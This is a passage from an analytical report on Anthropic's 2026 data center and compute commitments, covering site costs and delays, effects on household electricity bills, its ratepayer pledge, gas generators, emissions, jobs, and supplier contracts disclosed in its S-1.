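TeraWulf expects to spend $8.9 million per megawatt at Lake Mariner, within its original range of $8–10 million despite the delays. The delays hurt it through lost rent. By the end of September it had spent $2.9 billion of about $3.9 billion, or 74%, but only 23% of the capacity was earning rent. At a starting rent of roughly $1.6 million per megawatt per year, each month's delay to a building the size of CB4 or CB5 costs TeraWulf about $22 million. Interest on the project's debt is another $21 million a month, whether or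 not the buildings are open.

A delay leaves Anthropic with less computing power when demand is high, and Anthropic may also have to pay for idle chips. If its lease on a rack starts at delivery, a three-month wait for the building would use up 5% of the five-year term. Broadcom and the lenders can limit that waste by holding back racks until a hall is nearly ready.

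## Electricity, jobs and local opposition

Once complete, the three data centers in New York and Texas that Anthropic probably uses will need about 1,000 MW at full load, including cooling. Households and businesses draw on the same grids, and many fear they will pay for the data centers through their electricity bills.

### How a data center changes other customers' bills

An electricity bill covers both the energy and the network that delivers it, and a data center can raise the cost of either. When a utility has to build lines and substations for a data center, regulators often let it spread the cost over all its customers. In seven states served by PJM, the grid operator for much of the mid-Atlantic and Midwest, customers are paying for $4.4 billion of transmission upgrades for data centers from 2022 to 2024, according to the Kleinman Center for Energy Policy's *Ratepayer Protection Pledge*.

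The energy gets more expensive because grid operators run the cheapest power plants first, and the most expensive plant they need sets the wholesale price for all of them. A data center that runs day and night raises that price a little in normal times and a lot when supply is short. PJM also pays power plants to be available in future years, at a price set by auction. The consulting firm E3 attributes about half of the price increase between the 2024/25 and 2025/26 auctions to growing demand, and the rest to plant closures, changes to the auction rules and other limits on supply.

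But a large customer can also lower bills by sharing the fixed costs of the system. Suppose a utility has fixed costs of $1 billion a year, sells 10 terawatt-hours (TWh) and pays 4 cents for each kilowatt-hour (kWh) of energy. Its average cost is

$1 billion ÷ 10 TWh + 4 cents = 14 cents per kWh

A data center then adds 2 TWh a year, a steady load of about 230 MW, and pushes the price of energy up to 4.5 cents. If the utility needs no new equipment, the average falls:

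$1 billion ÷ 12 TWh + 4.5 cents ≈ 12.8 cents per kWh

It rises above 14 cents only if new equipment costs more than $140 million a year. The effect on households therefore depends largely on how much spare capacity the grid has and whether the data center pays its full share.

### What studies have found

Watten, Bistline and Blanford (2026) estimated in *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?* that a 10% increase in a state's data center capacity lowered residential electricity rates by about 0.4%. Capacity in the average customer's state grew by 160% between 2019 and 2024, which implies that rates were about 6% lower than they would have been without that growth.

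A simple comparison of states would be misleading, because developers may choose states where they expect cheap power. Watten and colleagues instead used the length of the highways planned for each state in 1947. The highway plan helps predict where data centers were built, but its designers could not have known today's electricity prices. The method fails if prices in states with long highways rose more slowly for some other reason, such as cheap wind power. The statistical link between highways and data centers was also rather weak, although a test designed for weak links still ruled out a price increase. Two of the three authors work for EPRI, the electricity industry's research institute.

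Other evidence on past effects mostly agrees. E3's *Understanding the Drivers of Rising Electricity Rates* (2026) reports that Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory reached similar results everywhere except PJM. Georgia Tech researchers, however, found a small average increase in some counties after the first data center arrived. In Virginia, where data centers use more than 20% of the electricity, an earlier E3 study found no evidence that they had shifted costs to households.

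Residential electricity rates roughly tracked inflation from 2019 to 2024, then rose by 6% in 2025, more than twice the inflation rate, according to Latitude Media's *Studies say data centers don't raise rates*. A Google-supported review from Columbia University, *The Effects of Load Growth on Electricity Prices in the United States*, attributes the jump to a range of regional problems and not to growing demand alone. Willison's *Covering electricity price increases from our data centers* quotes Bloomberg's finding that wholesale power near data centers cost up to 267% more in 2025 than five years earlier, though the pandemic had made power unusually cheap in 2020.

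The past may be a poor guide because data centers are now growing much faster. Watten and colleagues counted 21.3 GW of new data centers nationwide over ten years. In Texas alone, developers have announced 371 projects totaling 38.9 GW by 2030. *Data-center growth impacts household electricity costs more through wholesale prices* (Zhou, Xia and colleagues, 2026) models what would happen if all of them went ahead. In the main case, Texas households would pay 1.64 cents more per kWh from May to October, or $16.40 a month for a home that uses 1,000 kWh. Higher wholesale prices would cause 68% of the increase and transmission charges the rest. With the weather of other recent years, the increase would range from 1.28 to 2.26 cents per kWh.

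These figures are probably too high as a forecast, since developers rarely build everything they announce. But they don't contradict the earlier results, because Watten and colleagues warned that a shortage of supply could reverse the effect they found. Data centers probably didn't raise most Americans' bills before 2025, with PJM the most likely exception, but they could raise bills in Texas by 2030.

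### What Anthropic promised to pay

On 11 February 2026 Anthropic promised to cover any increase in consumers' electricity prices that its data centers cause. Its *Covering electricity price increases* said the company would pay for all the grid upgrades needed to connect the data centers, through higher monthly electricity charges, and help bring new power generation online to match their demand. Until that generation was online, it would work with utilities and outside experts to estimate the data centers' effect on prices and cover it. ARY News' *Anthropic to shoulder some costs* adds that the company intended to add new generation instead of buying credits or contracting for existing plants.

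The promise applies to data centers that partners develop for Anthropic's own use. The Register's *Anthropic says its datacenters won't spike your leccy bill* lists these in Niagara County, New York; Mitchell County, Texas; and southeast Louisiana. Lake Mariner is in Niagara County and Barber Lake is in Mitchell County, so the list is the strongest evidence that Anthropic uses those two sites. Abernathy is in neither county.

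Anthropic's promise does not cover capacity it leases in existing data centers. The company said only that it was exploring ways to address the effects there. The promise therefore probably excludes Amazon's New Carlisle campus. In early November, that campus had more than three times as much power as was probably running at the New York and Texas sites.

Anthropic gave no formula for the effect on prices and did not say who would check the estimate. The choice of formula matters. Zhou and colleagues modeled wholesale prices with 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the announced data centers, and the price increase did not grow evenly. The table divides the effect of each block of data centers equally among the data centers in it to find the share attributable to a 300 MW site, the size of Barber Lake.

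| Data centers in the model | Total wholesale increase per kWh | Monthly cost of one 300 MW site to a home using 1,000 kWh |
|---|---|---|
| First 9.7 GW | 0.67 cents | 21 cents |
| Second 9.7 GW | 0.71 cents | 1 cent |
| Third 9.7 GW | 0.76 cents | 2 cents |
| Last 9.7 GW | 1.12 cents | 11 cents |

For ten million households, roughly the number on the main Texas grid, the six-month bill could range from $0.7 million to $12 million, depending on the site's place in the queue. Anthropic could easily afford either amount, since the rent at Barber Lake averages about $380 million a year. But because the range is so wide, outsiders could not tell whether a payment was fair without seeing the calculation.

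Power lines built to connect the data centers last for decades, but the original Lake Mariner leases run for ten years. If Anthropic pays for these upgrades through monthly charges and leaves before they are paid off, other customers could have to pay the rest unless its contracts guarantee the full amount.

Anthropic also promised to cut its data centers' power use when demand peaks. This reduces the need for new power plants, but in Texas it could also shift transmission costs to other customers, because each customer's share depends on its demand at the summer peaks. When Zhou and colleagues left data centers out of the cost-sharing altogether, the increase for households rose from 1.64 to 1.87 cents per kWh.

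There is no public record so far of a payment to consumers. Global Data Center Hub reports that Anthropic repeated the promise in its share prospectus and disclosed a guarantee of up to $500 million for a data center company's power purchases. That guarantee protects the seller of the power, not households. The lack of recorded payments isn't yet evidence of a broken promise, because the first buildings opened only in 2026.

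### Microsoft's promises

Microsoft had made similar promises four weeks earlier in *Building Community-First AI Infrastructure* (2026). It said it would ask utilities and state regulators to charge it enough to cover the cost of serving its data centers, and that it would keep paying for the lines and substations they need. In Wisconsin it supported a new rate for "Very Large Customers" that would charge them the cost of supplying their electricity. It had also contracted for 7.9 GW of new generation in the Midwestern power market, more than twice what it was using there.

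A rate set by regulators is easier to check than Anthropic's estimate, because the state approves it and the utility has to apply it. But Anthropic was more explicit about wholesale prices. These cause about two thirds of the increase in Zhou and colleagues' model, so a company could pay for every line and substation it needs and still leave households with higher bills. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Vows Its Data Centers Won’t Boost Consumer Power Costs* (2026) found it unclear how Microsoft would achieve its goals.

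Microsoft limited its promises to data centers that it builds, owns and operates. That could exclude the Fairwater site near Atlanta, which QTS built and Microsoft rents. Anthropic's promise does cover sites that partners own.

Both companies were under political pressure. *Anthropic pledges to cover data center electricity costs* (Plautz, 2026) reported that the White House was already discussing a similar agreement with large technology companies. Seven of them signed its Ratepayer Protection Pledge in March, and the White House announced more than 200 new signatories in July (Pineda, 2026, *Trump administration touts more support for reducing datacenter power costs*). In January, several Democratic senators had proposed a law that would make AI companies pay for the price increases they cause.

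### Grid power now, gas generators later

The three likely sites in New York and Texas appear to rely mainly on the public grid, since developers chose them partly for their existing power lines or substations. Anthropic disclosed in its October 2026 prospectus (Form S-1) that some of its later data centers will have their own gas-fired power plants instead.

Marcellus Drilling News' *AI Giant Anthropic Tells Wall Street It Needs Gas—and Pipelines* (2026) reports that the disclosure appeared in a section on risks. Anthropic was less concerned about gas supply than about getting enough pipeline capacity. It will also bear the fuel costs, which Global Data Center Hub reports are uncapped. If a plant burns 9 million British thermal units (MMBtu) of gas per megawatt-hour, which is typical for a simple generator, each $1 increase in the gas price per MMBtu would cost Anthropic about $79 million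 a year for every gigawatt it used around the clock.

On 8 November 2026, the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had agreed to pay $3.4 billion for 1.7 GW of gas generators. According to *Anthropic buys $3.4bn of gas generators, FT reports* (Stan, 2026), Anthropic signed the deal in late September with OnePWR Solutions, a power supplier in San Antonio, Texas. OnePWR had ordered the generators from Caterpillar about two years earlier but needed money to complete the purchase. Anthropic at first planned to buy electricity from OnePWR, then took over the orders and the installation.

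The report relied on one unnamed source, and both companies declined to comment. But EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Bears Fuel Costs for Planned Gas-Powered Data Centers* (2026) reports partial confirmation from OnePWR's financial adviser, which lists a $3.4 billion sale of the company's power-generation platform to an unnamed AI lab.

In *Anthropic inks $3.4 billion deal for gas-powered data centers*, Hong (2026) called the deal the largest purchase of power equipment by an AI company. The purchase was unusual for Anthropic, which prefers to let partners own its infrastructure. The price is seven times what the company spent on all property and equipment in the first half of 2026.

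The generators would nevertheless be a small part of a data center's cost. They cost $2 billion per gigawatt, while a gigawatt of IT power costs about $38 billion, including the building and chips. If none were kept as spares, the 1.7 GW of generators could supply about 1.3 GW of IT power, enough for the whole original $50 billion project. Anthropic has not said where it will use them, but they are probably for later sites, since the first ones already have grid connections.

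On-site generation would help Anthropic keep its promise to consumers, because a data center with its own power plant competes less for electricity from the grid. In Zhou and colleagues' model, allowing gas plants beside the data centers reduced the increase in household costs from 1.64 to 0.92 cents per kWh. Households could still pay more if the additional demand for gas raised its price.

### Emissions and air permits

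Better Data Center Project's *How AI is powered* (2026) estimates that generating electricity for the sites Anthropic has contracted could emit 17–38 million tonnes of greenhouse gases in 2028. The middle estimate of 32 million is slightly more than California's power plants emitted in 2024. About 87% of the electricity would come from gas and 11% from coal. The group found that Anthropic had made no direct commitments to renewable energy in the United States, only in Norway and Canada.

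The estimate assumes that existing wind and solar farms are already producing all they can, so gas and coal plants have to meet any new demand. This is reasonable for the first years, but it overstates later emissions if the demand leads developers to build more wind and solar farms. The group also puts the emissions of Anthropic's power at 35% above the US average, but that average includes all existing nuclear, wind and solar power, so most large new loads would exceed it under this method.

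At the group's rate of about 0.48 tonnes per megawatt-hour, the three likely sites in New York and Texas would cause roughly a tenth of the middle estimate, if they used 70% of their capacity on average:

1,000 MW × 0.7 × 8,760 hours × 0.48 tonnes per MWh ≈ 2.9 million tonnes a year

On-site generators bring pollution closer to people living near a data center. Better Data Center Project expects Anthropic's sites to have about 2.5 GW of on-site gas, 80% of it from simple turbines and engines. These waste the heat in their exhaust, which a combined-cycle plant uses to make more electricity. Developers would prefer combined-cycle plants but face a wait of several years for the turbines, according to Fortune's *Data center gas plants to boost U.S. power emissions* (2026). The gas plants in Zhou and colleagues' model were mostly combined-cycle, so the generators Anthropic's sites are likely to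 use would pollute more than those plants for the same electricity.

Generators like these usually need air permits, and Anthropic is already connected to one dispute over such permits. It rents computing capacity at the Colossus data centers near Memphis, Tennessee, which Elon Musk's SpaceX owns and powers with gas turbines. Fortune's *AI giants are quiet on climate in sign of post-ESG Wall Street* (2026) reported in August that some of the turbines had no clean air permits. Anthropic replied that it was talking to residents and officials, including the mayor. SpaceX also faces a lawsuit over the turbines.

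Climate Power's *Anthropic Is Now a Worse-Polluting Data Center Company Than Elon Musk* (2026) says Anthropic's air pollution footprint has overtaken that of Musk's company. Climate Power is a campaign group and relies on its own tracker, so the claim needs independent support. Nobody can assess how the generators from OnePWR will affect local air until Anthropic discloses where they will run.

### 800 jobs for $50 billion

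Anthropic expected its project to create 800 permanent jobs and 2,400 construction jobs. The investment works out to $62.5 million per permanent job, but most of the money would go to chips. At Epoch AI's standard rates, land, construction and utilities would account for about $16 billion of the $50 billion, or $20 million per permanent job. At the average salary Fluidstack gave, the 800 permanent workers would earn a total of about $115 million a year.

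Anthropic's figure for permanent jobs is plausible. It averages 160 for each of the five sites in Epoch AI's study of the project's debt. Microsoft says a new data center typically employs thousands of people during construction and hundreds in operation. In Washington state, it had more than 1,300 construction workers in January 2026 and expected to have over 650 employees and contractors at all its operating sites by the end of 2027. That is about two construction workers for each permanent worker, compared with three in Anthropic's plan.

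The construction jobs are harder to judge because Anthropic didn't say how long they would last. Total employment may also rise by less than the number of construction jobs. Microsoft cites an estimate that the US construction industry is short of about 439,000 workers, so many of the people who build these data centers would otherwise have worked elsewhere. If Fluidstack succeeds in assembling data centers from factory-made modules, some of the work will also move away from the towns where the data centers are located.

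Tax revenue may matter more to local governments than jobs. Microsoft says it will not ask for reduced property tax rates, according to AI News' *Microsoft unveils Community-First AI Infrastructure plan for U.S. datacenters*. Anthropic's February promise contains no similar commitment.

Sales tax exemptions can be even more valuable, because the chips are expensive and wear out quickly. Texas has a state sales tax of 6.25%. At Epoch AI's rates, the servers and networks for Barber Lake would cost about $5.4 billion, so exempting them would save the owner about $340 million. If the site employed 160 people, that would be more than $2 million per permanent job. The owner could save again each time it replaced the chips.

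### Support and opposition near the sites

About 70% of Americans oppose having a data center near them, according to a survey that Watten and colleagues cite. Opponents worry about noise, air pollution, water and electricity bills. Local opposition blocked or delayed about $64 billion of US projects in two years, according to Data Center Watch figures reported in Sidley's *Proactive Risk Management in the Face of Opposition to Data Centers*.

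Supporters point to local jobs and tax revenue, and AI companies also cite competition with other countries. Anthropic has argued that overlapping permits and slow grid connections delay American projects for years, while China added more than 400 GW of power capacity in one year. Any national benefits do little to compensate a town for higher bills or dirtier air.

New York state senators introduced a bill in February 2026 to pause all new data center permits. The bill would also create a commission to look for ways to limit data centers' effect on electricity and gas rates (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Lake Mariner's three buildings for Fluidstack were already under construction, so the pause would be more likely to affect later expansion.

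The dispute in Texas is partly about gas power. Sidley describes a report from the environmental group EIP on 130 proposed gas plants in the state, many for data centers and cryptocurrency mines. EIP alleged that the permitting was unlawful and estimated that the plants could emit 115 million tonnes of greenhouse gases a year. Barber Lake is less directly involved in this dispute because it has a grid connection, but any OnePWR generators that Anthropic installs in Texas would be part of it.

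Officials announced plans in February 2026 for a data center in Hawesville, Kentucky. Skibell (2026) reported in *Bitcoin miner bets on AI with $19B deal in Kentucky* that local opposition had drawn attention in Washington by the summer. TeraWulf and Anthropic still signed their lease for the site in July. The data center will need about as much power as a medium-sized city.

Water is a particular concern around Atlanta, which Microsoft lists among the places facing water stress. Fairwater's closed cooling loop makes this concern much weaker there than at a data center with evaporative cooling, but the loop also uses more electricity, which makes the question of who pays for the power more important. In Wisconsin, Microsoft's main answer is the special rate for very large customers.

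Developers have also become more generous to win approval. Vaughan reports in *Why Amazon and Microsoft Are Taking Communities’ Side Against Utilities* that Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle are making better financial offers to towns and regulators, and have begun to side with consumers when utilities propose to charge the public for some of the costs.

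## How Anthropic's commitments grew during 2026

In the year after it announced the $50 billion project, Anthropic signed much larger contracts. By November 2026 it had promised its suppliers about $900 billion, most of it for computing and infrastructure, with some payments due as late as 2045. The original $50 billion would be about 6% of that.

### Microsoft and Nvidia, November 2025

On 18 November 2025, six days after the Fluidstack announcement, Anthropic agreed to buy $30 billion of computing capacity from Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. Introl's *Anthropic's $50 Billion Data Center Plan* lists the machines as Nvidia Grace Blackwell systems, the kind Microsoft installed at its Fairwater sites. Nvidia agreed to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic and Microsoft up to $5 billion, so both were funding a customer that would spend the money on their products.

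The contract has since grown to a minimum of $44.9 billion, payable from November 2026 to June 2033, according to Sean (2026) in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*. The increase probably pays for extra capacity, because the original agreement let Anthropic add up to 1 GW. The minimum averages $6.7 billion a year, which would rent about 420 MW at the $16 million per megawatt per year that 22V Research reported for Nvidia's newer systems.

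Anthropic can cancel the whole contract only if Microsoft breaches it, but it can cancel any block of capacity that Microsoft hasn't delivered. This right could be useful, because Microsoft told investors in October 2026 that some of the GPU capacity it rents from other companies was arriving late.

### Google, Broadcom and Amazon, spring 2026

In March 2026 Anthropic signed a contract with Google to host its computing on TPUs, and the two companies amended it several times through October. Anthropic must spend at least $121.3 billion on Google's services between April 2026 and July 2033. If it spends less, it pays Google the difference, an arrangement called a true-up.

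The agreement that Anthropic announced with Google and Broadcom in April covers later machines. inter.capital describes it as about 3.5 GW of TPUs, which Broadcom will supply from 2027 through 2031. Anthropic's equipment leases with Broadcom run for five years, as at Lake Mariner, where the leasing company AI XPV Platform owns the chips. Forlini puts the rent on Anthropic's five-year leases at $125.2 billion, excluding interest. Rent without interest is roughly the price of the equipment, so Epoch AI's standard rate for servers and networks gives an idea of the quantity:

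$125.2 billion ÷ $26 billion per GW ≈ 4.8 GW

The $34.5 billion of debt for the first TPUs would pay for about 1.3 GW at Epoch AI's flat rate. Adding the 3.5 GW from April also gives 4.8 GW, so the leases probably cover both orders. The match isn't conclusive, because newer TPUs may cost more than that rate.

Amazon's contract also dates from April. It runs for ten years, from May 2026 to April 2036, and requires Anthropic to spend at least $110.0 billion, again with a true-up. In return Anthropic gets up to 5 GW of Trainium2 and Trainium3 chips, which Amazon owns and runs. The two figures cannot describe the same amount of computing:

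$110 billion ÷ 10 years ÷ 5,000 MW = $2.2 million per MW per year

That is about the rent for a building with no chips in it. Epoch AI estimated an owner's yearly cost at $8.5 million per megawatt, and at that rate the minimum would pay for an average of only about 1.3 GW. Trainium chips may cost less than the Nvidia chips in that estimate, but probably not by a factor of four. Anthropic would therefore have to pay far more than $110 billion to use the full 5 GW for most of the decade.

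### SpaceX and the cost of short notice

These contracts will supply most of their capacity in later years, but Anthropic needed more capacity in 2026. In May it turned to SpaceX, which owns the Colossus data centers near Memphis and the Nvidia GPUs inside them. Under the first contract, Anthropic will pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, or about $45 billion in total, according to SpaceX's prospectus, as cited by Cape Fear Advisors. After further deals up to October, Anthropic had access to as much as $120.5 billion of computing through 2029.

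*Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) counts two agreements, which together will cost about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX delivers all the capacity. The second must therefore cost about $1.85 billion a month. At that rate, the $75.5 billion left after the first agreement would cover 41 months, roughly from the summer of 2026 to the end of 2029.

Either company can end the agreements on 90 days' notice, so Anthropic would owe the full amount only if both kept them going. They can give notice on the first agreement from January 2027 and on the second from March, so Anthropic could end both, or SpaceX could withdraw the capacity, by the end of May 2027.

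Anthropic said the short-term computing that gives it this flexibility "currently costs significantly more" than comparable capacity under its long contracts (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). It spent $5.0 billion on short-term capacity in the third quarter of 2026. Anthropic did not name the supplier, but SpaceX received $5.03 billion that quarter from an unnamed "Customer B", which Bloomberg identified as Anthropic. Because the two amounts are so close, most of the short-term capacity very probably came from SpaceX.

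SpaceX's price comes to about $37 billion a year at full delivery. At $16 million per megawatt a year, that would rent 2.3 GW, more than twice the 946 MW that Epoch AI estimated for Colossus 2, the larger of the sites. SpaceX must be charging well above that rate or planning to add a lot of capacity.

### A building in Kentucky

Anthropic's July 2026 agreement with TeraWulf differs from the others in covering a building and its power supply but no chips. TeraWulf will own the data center in Hawesville, Kentucky, and deliver up to 401 MW in stages across 2027 and 2028. Anthropic itself is the tenant, whereas Fluidstack is the tenant at Lake Mariner. The lease is worth $19 billion over 20 years, an average of about $2.4 million per megawatt per year.

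This is more than the $1.9 million per megawatt that Fluidstack pays on average at Lake Mariner, Barber Lake and River Bend, but the lease is longer, so annual increases would raise its average rent more. If the rent rises by 3% a year, as at River Bend, it would start at about $707 million, or $1.76 million per megawatt, and reach about $3.1 million per megawatt by the twentieth year. The starting rent would be around 10% higher than Fluidstack's estimated starting rents, a modest increase for a lease signed up to a year later.

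### Anthropic Direct: buildings early, chips later

Kentucky fits the Anthropic Direct approach of leasing chips separately and placing them in partner-run data centers. The plan developed over several months. The Decoder's *Anthropic recruits ex-Google data center veterans to build its own AI infrastructure* reported that Anthropic was discussing at least 10 GW of capacity over several years and had hired former Google managers to lead the work. Austin Globe's *Anthropic explores data center leases, report says* reported that by June 2026 Anthropic had signed more than a dozen preliminary agreements for US data centers with a combined capacity of more than 1 GW. It had also discussed financial support from Google, because a startup without a strong credit rating struggles to persuade landlords and lenders that it will pay.

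The strategy is "to secure data center capacity early while deferring larger accelerator investments", according to the prospectus, as quoted by Global Data Center Hub. Buildings have to come first because they take longer. In Kentucky, nearly two years will pass between the lease and the planned completion in the second quarter of 2028. Anthropic typically arranges computing capacity only 12 to 18 months before it becomes available. If it waited to lease a building until it was ready to order chips, the chips could arrive before the building was finished.

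Committing to the building alone also limits the loss if demand is lower than Anthropic expected. At Epoch AI's rate, equipping the Kentucky site would cost about $10.4 billion. If Anthropic leased the equipment for five years at 6% interest, its yearly costs would be roughly as follows:

| What Anthropic has leased | Average yearly cost |
|---|---|
| Kentucky building, without chips | $0.95 billion |
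| Chips and networks for the building | $2.5 billion |
| Both | $3.4 billion |

Excluding electricity, an empty building would cost less than a third as much as one full of idle chips. Chips last about five years, so Anthropic will probably have to buy a set about four times during the 20-year lease. At today's prices, four sets would cost about $42 billion, more than twice the total rent.

Waiting also lets Anthropic buy better chips. A building's power supply limits how many chips it can hold, so chips that do twice as much work per watt double its output. Anthropic runs Claude on Trainium chips, TPUs, and GPUs from Nvidia and AMD, and can choose whichever offers the best value when the building is nearly ready.

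Anthropic's freedom to choose chips after leasing a building is limited, because different racks need different amounts of power and cooling. Global Data Center Hub suggests that a building leased today can take whichever chips are available when it is finished, but the developer has to choose pipes, pumps and electrical equipment long before then, and changing them late is slow and expensive. Chips may also be scarce when Anthropic wants them, in which case it would pay rent on empty halls while customers waited for capacity.

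Anthropic judged having too few data centers to be the greater risk. In its prospectus, the company says that demand has consistently exceeded its available computing capacity and acknowledges that it has underestimated its needs in the past. It also expects to replace expensive short-term capacity with cheaper long-term capacity as its dedicated data centers open. Cape Fear Advisors concludes that Anthropic would probably drop the SpaceX agreements first, which is plausible because they are expensive and easy to end.

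### Nscale, Lambda and other suppliers

Anthropic also continued to rent complete systems, increasingly from neoclouds. Vested Finance's *Anthropic is spending billions to make sure AI demand never runs out* puts its contract with Nscale, a British neocloud, at roughly $45 billion over six years. Nscale will provide about 460 MW in the first building of its planned Monarch campus in West Virginia. The price shows how much more a site costs when the supplier provides the chips:

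$45 billion ÷ 6 years ÷ 460 MW ≈ $16.3 million per MW per year

That is almost seven times the average rent in Kentucky. It is also almost exactly the market price that 22V Research reported, so Anthropic doesn't seem to have received a discount for the size of its order.

Cape Fear Advisors (2026) calculates in *Adding it Up* that the yearly value of Anthropic's commitment to Nscale is about 23 times Nscale's revenue. Nscale therefore needs outside money to build the site, but the contract requires only that it use its "best efforts" to obtain financing. In September, Nscale applied to sell shares to the public, Deutscher (2026) reported in *Data center builder Nscale files for IPO after multibillion-dollar Anthropic deal*.

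Pulse 2.0's *Anthropic Reportedly Signs $35 Billion Lambda Cloud Deal* describes a $35 billion agreement with Lambda, an American neocloud, for 350 MW of capacity in Texas. At Nscale's price, that sum would pay for 350 MW for about six years. The lease arrangement is unusual: according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in the article, the leaseholder would be Nvidia, which supplies chips to the industry and is an investor in Anthropic.

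The building may be at Beacon Point, a 1 GW campus owned by Hut 8, which is also developing River Bend. In July, Hut 8 announced a 15-year, $19.6 billion lease there without naming the tenant, and the Financial Times identified the tenant as Nvidia. Neither the announcement nor the newspaper's report establishes that Lambda's machines will go there. If Lambda has no lease on a building, it cannot perform the contract, and $34.9 billion of Anthropic's commitment ends.

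According to *Anthropic, OpenAI Fight for Compute*, Anthropic agreed to buy up to 2 GW of AMD's GPUs, and AMD agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic. The purchase depends on further terms for price, financing and capacity.

Anthropic's 2026 agreements also include Theseus Infrastructure, with the Australian financial group Macquarie and Singapore's sovereign wealth fund GIC. Anthropic will also pay Akamai, a company best known for delivering web content, about $11.6 billion over seven years. Cape Fear Advisors found that deal in Akamai's filings, but Anthropic's prospectus doesn't name Akamai. A multi-year contract with CoreWeave, reportedly worth $6.8 billion, appears in neither company's filings with the Securities and Exchange Commission.

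| Supplier | What Anthropic gets | Period | Reported value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Cloud capacity on Nvidia chips | November 2026 to June 2033 | At least $44.9 billion |
| Google | Cloud capacity on TPUs | April 2026 to July 2033 | At least $121.3 billion |
| Amazon | Up to 5 GW on Trainium chips | May 2026 to April 2036 | At least $110.0 billion |
| SpaceX | Capacity on Nvidia chips | May 2026 to 2029 | Up to $120.5 billion |
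| TeraWulf | A 401 MW building, without chips | 20 years from delivery | $19 billion |
| Nscale | About 460 MW, with chips | Six years | About $45 billion |
| Lambda | 350 MW, with chips | Not disclosed | $35 billion |

In all seven deals, other companies own the buildings. Only in Kentucky does Anthropic have to arrange the chips separately.

### Power contracts that last 20 years

The longest commitments in the prospectus are for dedicated power and data centers. Some have initial terms of 20 years, with payments that rise every year. At 3% a year, the last payment would be 75% higher than the first.

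Some of these contracts are take-or-pay, so Anthropic owes the agreed amount even if its machines are idle. At sites with their own gas plants, idle machines would lower Anthropic's fuel bill but not its fixed payments.

A developer needs terms like these to borrow money for a power plant that will take decades to pay for itself, because the lender wants a customer who must keep paying even if fuel prices or demand change. Global Data Center Hub argues that such a plant depends almost entirely on Anthropic's ability to pay, whereas a company that leases out chips can at least take them back and sell them. This slightly overstates the difference, because chips lose value quickly and a gas plant near a transmission line could eventually sell its electricity to somebody else. But the plant would first need a grid connection, and developers often build on-site plants because a connection takes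 years.

The power contracts also last much longer than the equipment they will supply. One 20-year contract spans four consecutive five-year chip leases. If a future chip needed much less electricity for the same work, Anthropic could fill the site with more chips, but it could not easily reduce the amount of power it had agreed to buy.

### What Anthropic disclosed in its S-1

Until October 2026, outsiders had to piece these commitments together from announcements and press reports. On 26 October, Anthropic (2026) filed its S-1 in preparation for selling shares on Nasdaq. The filing lists purchase commitments separately from leases. Purchase commitments are fixed or minimum amounts that Anthropic must spend on goods and services, and the lease figure covers buildings and equipment that it has agreed to rent but has not yet begun using.

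| Obligation | End of 2025 | 30 June 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase commitments | $54.6 billion | About $265.6 billion | 4.9 times |
| Leases signed but not started | About $50.2 billion | About $321.4 billion | 6.4 times |

Microsoft's $30 billion contract alone could account for more than half of the purchase commitments at the end of 2025. Most of the June figure was probably for Microsoft, Google and Amazon, whose minimums totaled $276.2 billion in November. Google's share had risen since June, which would partly explain the larger November total.

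The leases are due to start between 2026 and 2028. Under American accounting rules, a company records a lease on its balance sheet only when it gains the use of the property, so Anthropic had not yet recorded these $321.4 billion as debt. It spent only $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026. Anthropic expects capital spending and leases to make up a growing share of its infrastructure spending, and the later purchase of gas generators would be an example.

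After 30 June, new and amended agreements added about $245 billion of minimum obligations. The first version of the S-1 left the overall total blank. Anthropic's first amendment to the S-1, on 2 November, gave a total of about $895.4 billion for purchase commitments and leases.

An amendment on 10 November raised the total to $900.9 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). It also gave a timetable, from which one can calculate the average yearly cost:

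| Period | Amount due | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| October 2026 to September 2027 | $70.7 billion | $70.7 billion |
| October 2027 to December 2030 | $380.9 billion | $117 billion |
| 2031 to 2045 | About $449 billion | $30 billion |

The payments are therefore heaviest in the late 2020s. The average is lower after 2030 because most of Anthropic's chip leases and cloud contracts will have ended by the mid-2030s, leaving mainly long leases on buildings and power. Anthropic would have to sign new contracts to keep those buildings full of chips, so the lower average does not mean that it expects to spend less. The SEC declared the registration effective on 18 November, the day Anthropic (2026) set the price of its shares.

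About $213.8 billion of the $895.4 billion, or 24%, was less certain than the rest. Either a party could already terminate these agreements, or they depended on conditions such as the supplier securing financing, a building or a permit. The agreements with Nscale, Lambda and AMD all have such conditions. Only $4.3 billion of the uncertain part was due by the end of September 2027, so if all of these deals collapsed, Anthropic would lose the future capacity but its near-term bills would barely change.

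How likely that is depends on whether neoclouds can still borrow. On 25 October Elon Musk wrote that debt markets had almost entirely closed to companies without substantial revenue from outside AI data centers. Musk runs SpaceX, which would gain if its smaller competitors failed, so his post is weak evidence. But Anthropic warned investors in the November amendment that suppliers who lose their financing might deliver capacity late, charge more for it or not deliver it.

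### Why published totals range from $530 billion to $900 billion

Between mid-October and mid-November 2026, readers could find at least five different totals for Anthropic's commitments:

| Total | Published by | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| $530 billion | Vaughan, October | Data center leasing deals, before the S-1 was public |
| $542–567 billion | Forlini, 26 October | One group of contracts plus an estimate for future TPUs |
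| About $800 billion | Mowshowitz, 28 October | Commitments in the first version of the S-1 |
| $895.4 billion | Anthropic, 2 November | Purchase commitments and leases, including those signed after September |
| $900.9 billion | Anthropic, 10 November | The same measure, updated |

Vaughan's *The Attractive Economics Behind Anthropic Data Center Sprint* gives the lowest figure, which covers only leasing deals. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, pairs that figure with a forecast of Anthropic's capacity: 1.4 GW in 2025, 5 GW in 2026, 9.5 GW in 2027 and more than 15 GW in 2028. The 1.3 GW that $50 billion would buy is less than a tenth of the capacity forecast for 2028.

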